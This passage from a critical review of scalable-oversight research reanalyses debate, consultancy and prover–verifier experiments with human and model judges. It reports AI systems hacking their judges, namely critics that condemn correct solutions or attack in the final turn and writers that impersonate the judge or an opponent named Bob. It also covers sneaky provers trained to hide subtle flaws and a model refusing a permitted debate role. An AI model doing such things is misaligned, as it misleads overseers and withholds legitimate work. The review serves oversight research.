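The same problem ended a more ambitious project at New York University. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes experiments in which people with no programming experience judged which of two outputs a short program would produce. Each of the two pilots had five judges and four questions. Every judge took part in two debates and two consultancies, so each pilot had ten of each. Debate accuracy was 80% in both pilots, while consultancy accuracy was 100% in the first and 90% in the second. In the first pilot, both wrong verdicts after debate were on the same question.

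The team doesn't regard this as evidence against debate. GPT-4 Turbo argued vaguely, and Claude 3 Opus refused to help when the prompt hinted at misleading anyone. On harder questions, the models defending the right answer made mistakes too. The team had planned from the start to use consultancy accuracy to check the experiment, and such high accuracy meant the models weren't exploiting the judges' ignorance.

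Using consultancy scores to choose settings is a reasonable check, but it can bias the evidence. If researchers drop the settings where consultancy scores high and keep those where it scores low, debate will look better by comparison, partly because some of the low scores are bad luck. Testing the consultant on separate questions first would avoid this.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) used open consultancy instead, so the model gave its own answer, which was usually right. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult questions on law, surgery or the constructed language Lojban after chatting with a model. Half of them first read model-written arguments for both answers. This half scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. According to the longer 2025 version of the paper, the arguments helped when the model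 was wrong.

In the main experiment, 106 people each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer, knew that it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4. Participants scored 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. Since GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, people who copied its answers would have done at least as well. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

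The intervals below are calculated from the published results and ignore clustering, except in the last row, which compares participants' average scores.

| Experiment | Judges | Verdicts per condition | Accuracy | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 | 154 and 96 | Debate 84%, consultancy 74% | +10 | 0 to +21 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | 19 | 87 and 76 | Debate 78%, consultancy 80% | −2 | −15 to +10 |
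| NYU code debates, first pilot | 5 | 10 and 10 | Debate 80%, consultancy 100% | −20 | −51 to +11 |
| NYU code debates, second pilot | 5 | 10 and 10 | Debate 80%, consultancy 90% | −10 | −42 to +24 |
| Recchia and colleagues, arguments for both answers | 192 | About 384 each | With 73%, without 69% | +4 | −2 to +10 |
| Recchia and colleagues, research suggestions | 106 | About 2,500 each | With 73%, without 74% | −1 | −3 to +1 |

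Only the last null result is precise. It rules out a benefit of more than about a point from the research suggestions, while Michael and colleagues' figures are consistent with GPT-4 debaters being ten points better than GPT-4 consultants.

The analysis behind the last row also shows how a null result can become statistically significant when a model doesn't fully account for clustering. Recchia and colleagues preregistered two analyses of whether the suggestions changed how much people improved, and both estimated an effect of about −0.16 on a log-odds scale. Comparing participants' average improvements gave p = 0.09, while a mixed-effects model, which analyses all the individual answers together, gave p = 0.010. The model accounted for differences in how well people judged but not in how much they improved. This made its standard error about a third smaller, so the comparison of averages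 is more reliable here.

Stopping early would have produced a different kind of false alarm. Among the first 67 participants, those with research suggestions did significantly worse (p = 0.027), but the next 39 showed no such effect.

### 92 debate judges and 80 consultancy judges

The largest recent experiment with human judges is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues. It covers 100 questions on ten scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft and black-hole images. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and no text was hidden from the judge. Participants chose between two statements, took part in a debate or consultancy, and chose again. Each person judged only one session, so repeated verdicts by the same judge aren't a problem.

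Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507, although the participant counts for the five conditions in their results add up to 493. They removed people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and randomly dropped others to balance the number who began with true and false beliefs about the topic. The attention check came after the debate or consultancy, so it could have removed different kinds of people from each condition.

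The published percentages can be turned back into whole numbers of judges:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.25%) |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.75%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Change in accuracy | +16.3 points | −2.5 points |
| 95% interval | +6.6 to +26.0 | −16.8 to +11.8 |

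The intervals depend on the people who changed their minds. If b judges out of n move from wrong to right and c move from right to wrong, the change in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and approximately

variance of the change = [b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n²

For debate, the variance is [23 − 225/92] / 92², or 0.0024, so the standard error is 4.9 points. For consultancy, the standard error is 7.3 points, which is larger mainly because more judges changed their minds and their changes nearly cancelled out.

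The published p-values, 0.028 for debate and 1.0 for consultancy, come from McNemar's test, which checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain. They include a Holm–Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, which multiplies the smallest raw p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and raises any adjusted value that would be lower than the one before it. An exact test on the counts gives raw p-values of 0.0026 for debate and 0.86 for consultancy, so debate's improvement remains statistically significant after a roughly elevenfold correction.

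### One significant result and one non-significant result

Carro and colleagues summarise these results as "Debate improves accuracy, whereas consultancy does not." The two p-values can't establish that contrast, because each comes from testing one protocol against no change, not from comparing debate with consultancy. Consultancy's interval reaches +11.8 points, well inside debate's interval, so the data don't rule out a substantial gain from consultancy.

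Such a contrast can be misleading, as one of the paper's own results with a model judge shows. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged without instructions about what to believe, its accuracy fell by 7.8 points after consultancy (p = 0.041) and by 6.3 points after debate (p = 0.068). Only the first decline is statistically significant, but the two differ by just 1.5 points.

The proper test subtracts one change from the other, which for the human judges gives debate an advantage of 16.3 − (−2.5) = 18.8 points. The groups contain different people, so the variances add, and the standard error is √(4.9² + 7.3²) = 8.8 points. The 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 36.0 points, with p = 0.03 before any correction. This result favours debate, but much less decisively than the separate p-values of 0.0026 and 0.86 suggest. If the true advantage were ten points, a study of this size would have only about a 20% chance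 of detecting it.

Part of debate's 18.8-point advantage comes from differences in the judges' initial accuracy. Debate judges were ten points less accurate at the start, so more of them had a wrong answer to correct. Among judges who started out wrong, debate corrected 19 of 54 (35%) and consultancy corrected 16 of 39 (41%). Among judges who started out right, debate misled 4 of 38 (11%) and consultancy misled 18 of 41 (44%). If half of each group had started out right, these rates would give debate a 13.8-point advantage, with an interval from 0.3 to 27. Comparing only the final accuracies gives an advantage of 8.9 points, with an interval from −6 to 24.

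These rates also suggest that debate's advantage over consultancy came from misleading fewer judges who were already right, rather than from correcting more who were mistaken. One would expect this when half of the consultants are arguing for the wrong answer.

None of these intervals accounts for the grouping of judgments into ten topics. If changes of mind on the same topic correlate at just 0.05 and topic effects differ between the protocols, the interval for the 18.8-point advantage widens to between −1 and 39 points. Pay also differed, averaging £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. The evidence still leans towards debate over this form of consultancy, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

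Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people a related question that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not significantly above chance. They suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because this accuracy was close to the 57.6% in the main debate condition. But their interval for the difference between the two conditions runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so most of the benefit could also have disappeared.

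Majority voting by groups of three judges also raised accuracy significantly, from 43.1% to 62.5%. But Carro and colleagues formed these groups from people who had already taken part in the debate and deliberation experiments, so this is not an independent confirmation. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Comparing two of the model judges directly strengthens the evidence that debate affected them differently. After debate, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = 0.044) and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068). The reversal counts give intervals of +1.8 to +9.3 points for GPT-5.2 and −11.1 to −1.6 for Claude. Their changes differ by 11.9 points, with an interval from about 6 to 18. Most debates appeared twice, with the arguments in opposite order, but the interval for this difference would stay above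 zero even if each pair were counted as one observation.

Claude's confidence interval excludes zero even though its published p-value is above 0.05, because only the p-value was corrected for multiple tests. Before correction, the p-value was 0.017. Carro and colleagues corrected the model results separately for each research question, so whether a result counts as significant depends partly on which other tests are grouped with it.

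The title's contrast between people and models is less well supported. The unprompted commercial models were already right 84% to 93% of the time before the debate, so they had less room to improve than people, who started at 41%. The order of the arguments also strongly affected some small models. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second.

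### What human judges add

The more than 75,000 model verdicts that Carro and colleagues collected can't replace their 507 human verdicts. Running Claude Sonnet 4 another thousand times gives a better estimate of how it judges, but doesn't show how much judges vary in knowledge, beliefs or care, or how the people who might supervise an AI system would respond.

After consultancy, people's average confidence rose from 57% to 73% while their accuracy stayed about the same, but Claude's confidence fell from 85% to 81%. An experiment with Claude as the only judge would not have revealed the danger that a lone adviser makes people more confident without making them more accurate.

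A model instructed to imitate a person can be a poor substitute for a human judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after debate and fell by 1.3% after consultancy. Model judges given matching backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the people, so using the models in their place would have overstated how well human oversight works.

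People can also be ignorant of an answer in a way that is hard to arrange for a model. The science-fiction stories in Michael and colleagues' experiment are in the public domain, and GPT-4 had probably seen them in training, which would be a problem if it were the judge. Human judges had almost no idea of the answer before the debate began. (Khan and colleagues also found that debate helped human judges on questions about these stories.)

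Recruiting more judges doesn't remove every source of error. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, questions varied about three times as much as participants on the log-odds scale, so adding judges for the same 48 questions would leave much of the uncertainty. Judges also learn as they work. In Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, workers' accuracy rose by about four points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. Giving each person a single debate avoids this learning effect, but it measures beginners, while a real oversight programme would probably train its judges and keep them for months.

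## Training models to debate

The case for debate as a training method depends on a handful of experiments that trained the debaters.

### Two early experiments with hidden stories

In 2023, Radhakrishnan, a researcher at Anthropic, trained versions of Claude 2 to argue for opposite answers to questions about a story the judge could not read. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's and earned more reward the more strongly the judge favoured its answer. When Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers, its accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. But the debaters' skill was not strongly linked to the judge's accuracy, so the gain may have come from training the judge.

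Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did find such a link. They trained Llama-3-8B with a form of direct preference optimisation, which compares two of the model's own speeches and makes the one that did better with the judge more likely. The judge, whose weights stayed fixed, was four points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same debaters before this training (p < 10⁻⁶). Training a consultant the same way brought no clear gain.

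The p-value is smaller than 433 test questions can support if each question counts once. Four points is about 17 extra correct verdicts. Even if 17 verdicts improved and none got worse, an exact test would give p = 0.000015. The published value must come from repeated verdicts on the same questions, or from a finer measure such as the judge's confidence. Either way, the results come from checkpoints (saved versions) of a single final round of training for each protocol. Debate also had its own learning rate in that round. Arnesen and colleagues describe it as lower than the usual 10⁻⁵ but print it as 5⁻⁵, which is higher.

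Rebuttals seem to have contributed little to the judge's accuracy. Across all checkpoints, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 68% with a single consultant. It was right 75% of the time when it read arguments from two consultants side by side, neither of whom had seen the other's arguments.

### Two similar studies with different conclusions

In 2026, two teams trained debaters without a hidden story or assigned answers. Wells, Velja and colleagues published a research update, and Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed in August. Both teams used mathematics problems and the setup of writer, critic and fixed judge described earlier. For comparison, both also trained a model without a critic as a baseline and a model on the correct answers as a ceiling.

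Wells and colleagues found that the solutions became more accurate under every protocol. With the weaker of their two judges, debate fell between the baseline and the ceiling, as they had predicted. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotive language. In a version with two turns each, the critic first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the writer could no longer reply.

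Kenton and colleagues reported the opposite trend in the judge. Its MCC held up under debate and fell steadily in the baseline, where the writer had learned to exploit it. The two experiments differ in many ways that could account for this:

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debater's own model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Debater | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
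| Problems | The harder questions in MATH, which the debater could mostly solve before training | Problems like those in AIME, on which the judge model scores about 66% and the debater starts slightly lower |
| Hidden reasoning | At most 768 tokens (word pieces) | No length limit |
| Critique | At most 768 tokens, or nearly 600 words | 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Weight updates | LoRA | All weights |
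| Training runs | One seed per protocol | Three baseline, four debate, one ceiling |

Kenton and colleagues suggest that Wells and colleagues had to shorten the debater's reasoning because the problems Wells's team used were too easy for it. Kenton's team emphasise that they used harder problems, stronger models and full weight updates. Critique length is at least as plausible an explanation, because both teams saw the critic take over when it could write at length.

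In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs where the critic had no word limit. They consider judge hacking the default result of debate training unless something restricts the players. Wells and colleagues allowed critiques up to about four times as long as the highest limit in the main Google DeepMind runs. Swapping the two limits and changing nothing else would test whether the limits explain the different results.

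A word limit doesn't make the critic honest. One of the critic's prompts told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. When allowed 150 words, it turned to bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate. The limit apparently keeps these tactics from overwhelming the judge, but it also leaves less room to explain a subtle error.

The limit was also a response to an earlier failure. The four debate runs therefore show that debate training can work once someone has found suitable settings, but not how often a new team would succeed with its first choice. The preliminary runs suggest that a first choice might well fail.

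Wells and colleagues' finding of critic hacking is better supported than their ranking of the protocols by accuracy. Critic hacking appeared with both of their judges, though more slowly with the stronger one, and again in another company's models. The ranking comes from a single seed, and the protocols' curves were no longer clearly separated when the debater's own model was the judge. Wells and colleagues also spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline's, and they caution against reading much into the comparison.

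### Better solutions from a worse judge

Solutions can improve while the judge gets worse because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem, so it needs only a difference in reward between correct and wrong attempts. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 solutions are correct, and that a hostile critic has caused the judge to accept only 10% of the correct ones and 3% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right only 27% of the time, and its MCC is about 0.10. But a correct solution still receives an average reward of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for a wrong one, so training continues to favour correct solutions.

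Kenton and colleagues intend to deploy only the writer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and they accept that the critic may lie if the solutions improve. By that standard, the rising accuracy in Wells and colleagues' experiments is a success, even though the judge was misled.

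However, the arrangement is fragile. In the example, the reward gap between right and wrong solutions is only seven percentage points, so a modest additional bias could erase or reverse it. A developer without correct answers to check against would see only that the judge was rejecting almost everything.

### A two-point lead in peak accuracy

Kenton and colleagues trained the baseline with three seeds. They ran debate four times, once at each word limit and once with a different critic prompt. The ceiling comes from a single run. Debate's peak accuracy was 74.7% and the baseline's was 72.6%, and they report a probability of 0.9987 that debate's is higher.

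The published 95% intervals are enough to reconstruct that probability. For debate, the lower end of the interval is 1.05 points below the average, and for the baseline it is 0.89 points below. Dividing by 1.96 gives standard errors of 0.54 and 0.45 points. The difference of 2.11 points has a standard error of √(0.54² + 0.45²), or 0.70 points, so z is about 3.0, which corresponds to a normal probability of 0.9987.

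Standard errors this small imply about 6,600 independent answers for debate and 9,600 for the baseline. The calculation treats every answer as an independent draw and includes no other source of noise, a weakness Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If there were four answers per question, with difficulty spread as in Miller's simple case, the design effect would be 2, and z would fall to 2.1 and the probability to 0.983. Scoring both protocols on the same questions would raise z, because some of the variation in difficulty would cancel out.

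Correcting for shared questions still doesn't account for variation between training runs. With four runs in one group and three in the other, the standard error of the difference is √(1/4 + 1/3), or about 0.76, times the between-run standard deviation. At the usual 0.05 level, a t-test with five degrees of freedom requires a difference of at least 2.57 standard errors. The 2.11-point lead is therefore significant only if the between-run standard deviation is below 2.11 / (0.76 × 2.57), or about 1.1 points.

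| Between-run standard deviation (points) | Standard error of the lead (points) | 95% interval for the lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | +1.1 to +3.1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | +0.1 to +4.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.8 to +6.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | −3.8 to +8.0 |

The published comparison pools the runs, so their actual standard deviation isn't available. Kenton and colleagues say the debate runs had similar peaks and varied about as much as the baseline runs. Several studies of language models with reliable rewards found standard deviations of one point or less, so the standard deviation here could be below 1.1.

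Evaluation noise accounts for much of that allowance. The pooled totals imply roughly 1,600 answers for each debate run's peak and 3,200 for each baseline run's. Sampling that many independent answers gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 points for a debate run and 0.8 for a baseline run. To stay below the threshold, real differences between training runs would have to be no more than about half a point. That limit is somewhat higher if every run answered the same questions.

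The claim that debate recovers 45% of the gap is even weaker, because it also depends on the single ceiling run. With a standard deviation of one point in all three groups, an approximate 95% interval for that figure is 14% to 76%.

### Choosing the peak and scoring it on the same answers

The reported peaks are also likely to be too high. For each run, Kenton and colleagues used a sliding window of three evaluation steps to find the point in training with the best validation accuracy. They then reported accuracy on the same answers they had used to choose that window, so the result includes some luck, as CURL's maximum scores on Atari did.

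This matters more because debate probably gained more from it than the other protocol did. Debate's accuracy stays near the maximum for much of training, so more of its windows could score highest by chance, and each of those windows contains fewer answers.

Suppose a debate run has ten independent windows with the same true accuracy, while a baseline run has only three before its accuracy falls. On average, the best of ten windows scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the true accuracy, and the best of three about 0.85. With the evaluation noise estimated above, picking the best window would add 1.6 or 1.7 points to debate's peak and 0.7 to the baseline's. The difference of about one point is nearly half the published lead. The window counts are guesses, but the example shows that this bias can be as large as the other errors.

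Using half of the validation questions to choose the checkpoint and the other half to score it would remove this problem. Reporting accuracy at a training step chosen in advance would also work, and would be closer to real use, since a developer without correct answers couldn't tell when accuracy peaked.

### Judge MCC over the whole of training

Kenton and colleagues call the higher peak modest and consider the stability of the judge and of accuracy more important. The evidence for stability is better, since judge MCC holds up for much longer under debate than in the baseline, and accuracy plateaus instead of falling.

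A permutation test gives a rough measure of how surprising this would be if the protocol made no difference. There are 35 ways to label four of the seven runs "debate". If all four debate runs kept a higher judge MCC than all three baseline runs, only one of the 35 labelings gives that result, so the one-sided p-value is 1/35, or 0.029, and the two-sided value is 0.057. With seven runs split this way, the test cannot give a smaller p-value, however large the effect. The published curves pool the runs, so complete separation is an assumption, although Kenton and colleagues say the individual debate runs behaved similarly.

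Changes in the models' outputs support the quantitative results. In the baseline, the writer began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60% of the way, almost all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. A pattern this strong is unlikely to be an artifact of the evaluation sample.

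Kenton and colleagues report that every model they trained directly on a judge's verdicts learned to hack the judge, including in a version of the training that showed the judge two solutions at once and in one that required numbered steps of limited length.

This breadth is valuable because bugs can produce or hide this kind of result. Both Kenton and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) as evidence that training on imperfect feedback teaches models to mislead. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reanalyzed one of that paper's settings. With bugs fixed and a newer model, the training appeared to improve the model's true performance instead.

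The debate result also held when the prompts changed. Kenton and colleagues instructed the writer to give convincing wrong answers, and in another experiment they also told the critic to mislead the judge. Accuracy started much lower when the writer had these instructions, but training raised it to a similar peak, so prompts may matter less for trained debaters than for the fixed ones Elasky and colleagues tested.

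Weakening the judge changed the results more. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, its MCC held up best in debates with a rebuttal, less well in debates without one and worst in the baseline. They had seen no benefit from a rebuttal with the normal judge, but had expected extra rounds to help a weak one. The results fit that expectation, though if there was only one run of each kind, chance alone would produce this order one time in six.

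Calling the normal judge's MCC "stable" is slightly too strong. Kenton and colleagues write that the weakened judge's MCC fell in three-turn debates at a similar rate to the normal judge's in two-turn debates, so the normal judge's must have been falling slowly. Debate delayed the damage throughout these runs, but a longer run might still have ended in hacking.

### The missing matched baseline

Debate runs also trained more slowly, because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep two-player training stable and used only half of each batch to train the writer's solutions. They report no baseline with the same changes. The permutation test therefore compares debate at a low learning rate with single-player training at a higher one, and more seeds of the same two setups would not separate the effect of debate from that of slower training.

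The difference could be large. As a crude estimate, assume that a model changes in proportion to its learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Over a full debate run, the writer would then change as much as a baseline writer does in a quarter of its training, or an eighth if the smaller share of the batch also halves its progress. Impersonation in the baseline did not reach 90% until 30% of the way through training, so a baseline writer that changed as slowly as the debate writer might have finished training before the hacking became severe.

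However, slow training can't easily explain why debate's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through and stayed high. The baseline's accuracy peaked quickly and then fell, with no comparable plateau. If speed were the only difference, debate's accuracy would have risen and fallen in the same way, but more slowly. Kenton and colleagues also tested writers and critics against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Both players appeared to stop improving by around the 40% mark, with no clear sign that they were cycling through strategies.

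Other experiments come close to the missing control. Preliminary runs that allowed debates to end in a draw, or that used a fixed critic, did no better than the baseline. If those runs also used the lower learning rate, slow training alone did not prevent hacking. But the paper doesn't give their learning rates, and the runs with a fixed critic may not have needed a lower one.

Kenton and colleagues infer from these trials that training the critic alongside the writer is essential. By contrast, Arcadia Alignment, which imitated training by selecting from many samples, found almost no benefit from a better critic. The two results conflict only if selection is a good substitute for training, and preliminary runs are only weak evidence that it isn't.

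The baseline's prompt may also have encouraged the writer's most striking trick, faking an opponent's approval. The published prompt for the writer includes a warning that an opponent named Bob will scrutinise the solution. The baseline seems to have used this prompt even though it had no critic, and its judge received a note that Bob was absent. In one example, the writer plays Bob itself, checking each step and reporting that Bob can't find any flaws. The judge accepted this solution, which gave 128 as the answer to a counting problem whose correct answer is 704. Removing Bob from the prompt might have prevented this trick, although the writer also impersonated the judge.

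The most useful addition would be three baseline runs with a quarter of the learning rate, half the batch size and no mention of an opponent. A check that takes less compute is to plot judge MCC against how far each model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, instead of against training steps. If debate kept a higher MCC at the same distance, slower learning could not be the whole explanation.

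Together, these results make it likely that a critic with a tight word limit slows judge hacking in this setup. They don't establish how much of the delay comes from the critic, and the size of any gain in peak accuracy remains very uncertain.

### Prover–estimator debate with small models

In a long argument, a dishonest debater can break a false claim into many smaller claims and hide the error where nobody can find it. Prover–estimator debate, a version of debate that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, tries to solve this problem. A prover divides the main claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it judges to be badly wrong, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough to check. Under certain assumptions, honest provers do well and dishonest ones do not.

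Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models to play this game on questions about long stories. Both players started from Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, and larger commercial models checked the final subclaims. The estimator was trained to minimise the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it gave a claim and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). The prover was trained with GRPO and earned reward for exposing the estimator's errors.

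Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated and its accuracy stayed near 60%, while the prover's average reward remained mostly negative. Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives don't translate into behaviour that models can learn by gradient-based training.

Guan and Hou's own measurements suggest a simpler explanation, that the prover hardly trained. The KL divergence, which measures how far the prover's output probabilities had moved from those of the starting model, stayed almost flat. The prover was updated only every fifth iteration, so it got at most 20 updates in 100 iterations. Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. Yet they write in their abstract that the agents converged on strategies that exploit the estimator or convey no information. A prover that barely changed can't have converged on a strategy,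 and its failure is weak evidence about the incentives it was supposed to follow.

The Brier scores are also hard to interpret. An estimator that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the correct answer is, and the estimator in the printed debate stays close to 0.5. In the comparison without training, some episodes received a perfect score of zero because the estimator failed to produce a valid probability. If a fifth of the outputs were invalid and given a score of zero, an estimator that otherwise always output 0.5 would appear to improve from 0.25 to 0.20. Excluding invalid outputs and reporting how often they occur would avoid this.

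Guan and Hou deny that the failure is only a matter of scale, but they also list model size and computing power among its likely causes. They tried models with three and eight billion parameters, which showed no clear learning either. The largest model took four days to complete 120 iterations, enough for about 24 prover updates if it followed the same schedule. Failures at three sizes don't show whether a larger or better-trained model would succeed. In the printed debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims don't follow from the claims they are meant to support.

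Arnesen and colleagues also used an eight-billion-parameter model and questions from the same collection, but they first trained the model to imitate existing debates. Further training then raised its estimated win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. Their game was simpler, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result shows that a model of this size can learn to debate about these stories. A lack of suitable starting ability therefore explains the flat results better than a general conflict between debate and gradient-based learning does.

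A positive control would help separate these explanations. The same training code could first reward the prover for something easy, such as writing subclaims in a required format. If the prover still didn't change, the problem would be the training setup or the amount of training. If it learned the format but still didn't learn to debate, the incentives or the difficulty of the task would be more plausible causes.

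Guan and Hou also report no results for their baselines, in which a single model answers directly or a conventional debate takes place, or for accuracy on held-out questions, which they say they measured. The analysis of the models' internal representations that the abstract mentions is missing too. Without the baseline results, there is no evidence that prover–estimator debate did worse than either alternative.

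Their account of earlier work also needs checking. They credit *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* to Michael, Shlegeris and Perez, but its authors are Michael, Mahdi and five others. In that study, debate beat consultancy only when people did the arguing, but their account presents it as showing that debate can surface relevant information when individual models are unreliable. Another reference, to a 2019 paper on disagreements, lists the same first ten authors as a 2022 paper about testing language models, which suggests that the entry is wrong.

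## Prover–verifier games

Most of the debate-training experiments kept the judge fixed, so a trick that fooled it once would keep working. In a prover–verifier game, the judge also trains on tricks that have fooled it. The version Kirchner and colleagues ran at OpenAI uses the correct answers throughout training, whereas Kenton and colleagues' debate loop never used them. It therefore tests whether training can make solutions easier to check when the correct answers are known, but not whether anyone could supervise a model without them.

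### The training loop

Kirchner and colleagues combined a set of grade-school mathematics problems with 100,000 synthetic ones and split them in half, so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem. Both players were models from the GPT-4 family. Each round had four steps:

1. Collect solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong ones.
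2. Train the verifier to score a correct solution above a wrong solution to the same problem. The loss for a pair is −log σ(v_correct − v_wrong), where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. With scores of 1 and 0, the verifier gives the right ordering a probability of 73%.
3. Train one prover with PPO. For each problem, a prompt assigns it the helpful or the sneaky role at random. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
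4. Stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Reset both models to their starting weights, add the new prover's solutions to the mixture and begin again.

Because of the reset, only the verifier's training data change from one round to the next. The main measure of the verifier's robustness is the number of training steps the sneaky prover needs to fool it. If that number is higher in round 3 than in round 1, the verifier's extra training examples are the likely reason.

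### Signed and gated rewards

Kirchner and colleagues tried three formulas for the prover's reward. The simplest is the verifier's score alone, with no roles. The other two, the signed and gated rewards, also depend on the prover's role and on whether the solution is correct. Let v be the verifier's score for a solution and v̄ the average score of the solutions that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. A solution fits the prover's role if it is correct and the prover is helpful, or if it is wrong and the prover is sneaky.

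- Signed reward: if v is above v̄, the reward is v − v̄ for a solution that fits its role and −(v − v̄) for one that doesn't. If v is not above v̄, the reward is −1 either way.
- Gated reward: v for a solution that fits its role, and −2 for one that doesn't.

Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions with an average score of zero:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed reward | Gated reward |
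|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Correct | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The theory behind the game requires every solution that fits the prover's role to earn more than every solution that doesn't. The gated reward meets this condition, but the signed reward doesn't, because the convincing wrong solution in the second row earns more than the unconvincing correct one in the third.

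The signed reward nevertheless worked better. With it, the sneaky prover needed more and more steps to succeed as the rounds went on. With the gated reward, the number of steps fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose only from round 5 onward. A team that followed the theory would have tried the gated reward first and could have concluded after three or four rounds that the game does not make verifiers more robust.

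Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the gated reward quickly leads the two roles to write in different styles. If 90% of helpful solutions are correct and 90% of sneaky ones are wrong, a verifier can be right 90% of the time by recognising the style, without checking any arithmetic. To test this, they trained a very small model to tell which role had written a solution. It could do so easily throughout training with the gated reward, but with the signed reward it did little better than chance by the last round.

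That result supports the explanation, but the comparison may have put the gated reward at a disadvantage. Kirchner and colleagues chose the mixture of old and new solutions using the signed reward, then reused that mixture for the gated one. They acknowledge that poorly chosen settings or too few rounds might explain the gated reward's results.

### Verifier size and the data mixture

The game's success also depended on the verifier's size, which Kirchner and colleagues measured by the computing power used in pretraining, relative to the prover's.

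| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result with the signed reward |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers, illegible solutions |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Similar dynamics at every size |
| Equal | Accurate provers, but illegible solutions and no gain in robustness |

With the smallest verifier, the prover's solution to a problem about a father's age opened with a long string of filler phrases and ended with "385 dollars". Kirchner and colleagues suggest that such a small model may be unable to check solutions at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. Here too, they can't rule out badly chosen settings. They also don't state how many seeds they used. If they ran each size only once, a failure could also be bad luck, like the failed PPO runs in Tanaka and Mahmood's control tasks.

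Kirchner and colleagues mainly tuned the mixture of solutions from different rounds. They tuned it for a verifier 1/1,000 the size of the prover, "based on whether training robustness increases across rounds". Increasing robustness is also one of the paper's main findings, so for this verifier the finding is partly a result of how they tuned the mixture.

If the extra data had no effect, the number of steps would rise from each round to the next in only 1 of 120 five-round sequences, on average, because five different numbers have 120 possible orders. Such a rise would be fairly strong evidence if the team had run only one sequence. If the team had tried ten mixtures and kept the best, the chance of at least one showing such a rise by luck would be about 8%. The paper doesn't give the number of mixtures.

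Verifiers whose mixture nobody tuned provide better evidence. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers only to fool the verifier, using three different rewards. After the first round, none of these provers fooled a verifier 1/100 their size within 8,000 steps, though testing three kinds of attack can't show that a verifier would resist all of them. The training dynamics also looked similar when the prover started from a model without extra training on mathematics. This is the closest the paper comes to a repeated run, though it changed more than the seed.

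### 75 human judges and a pilot with ten

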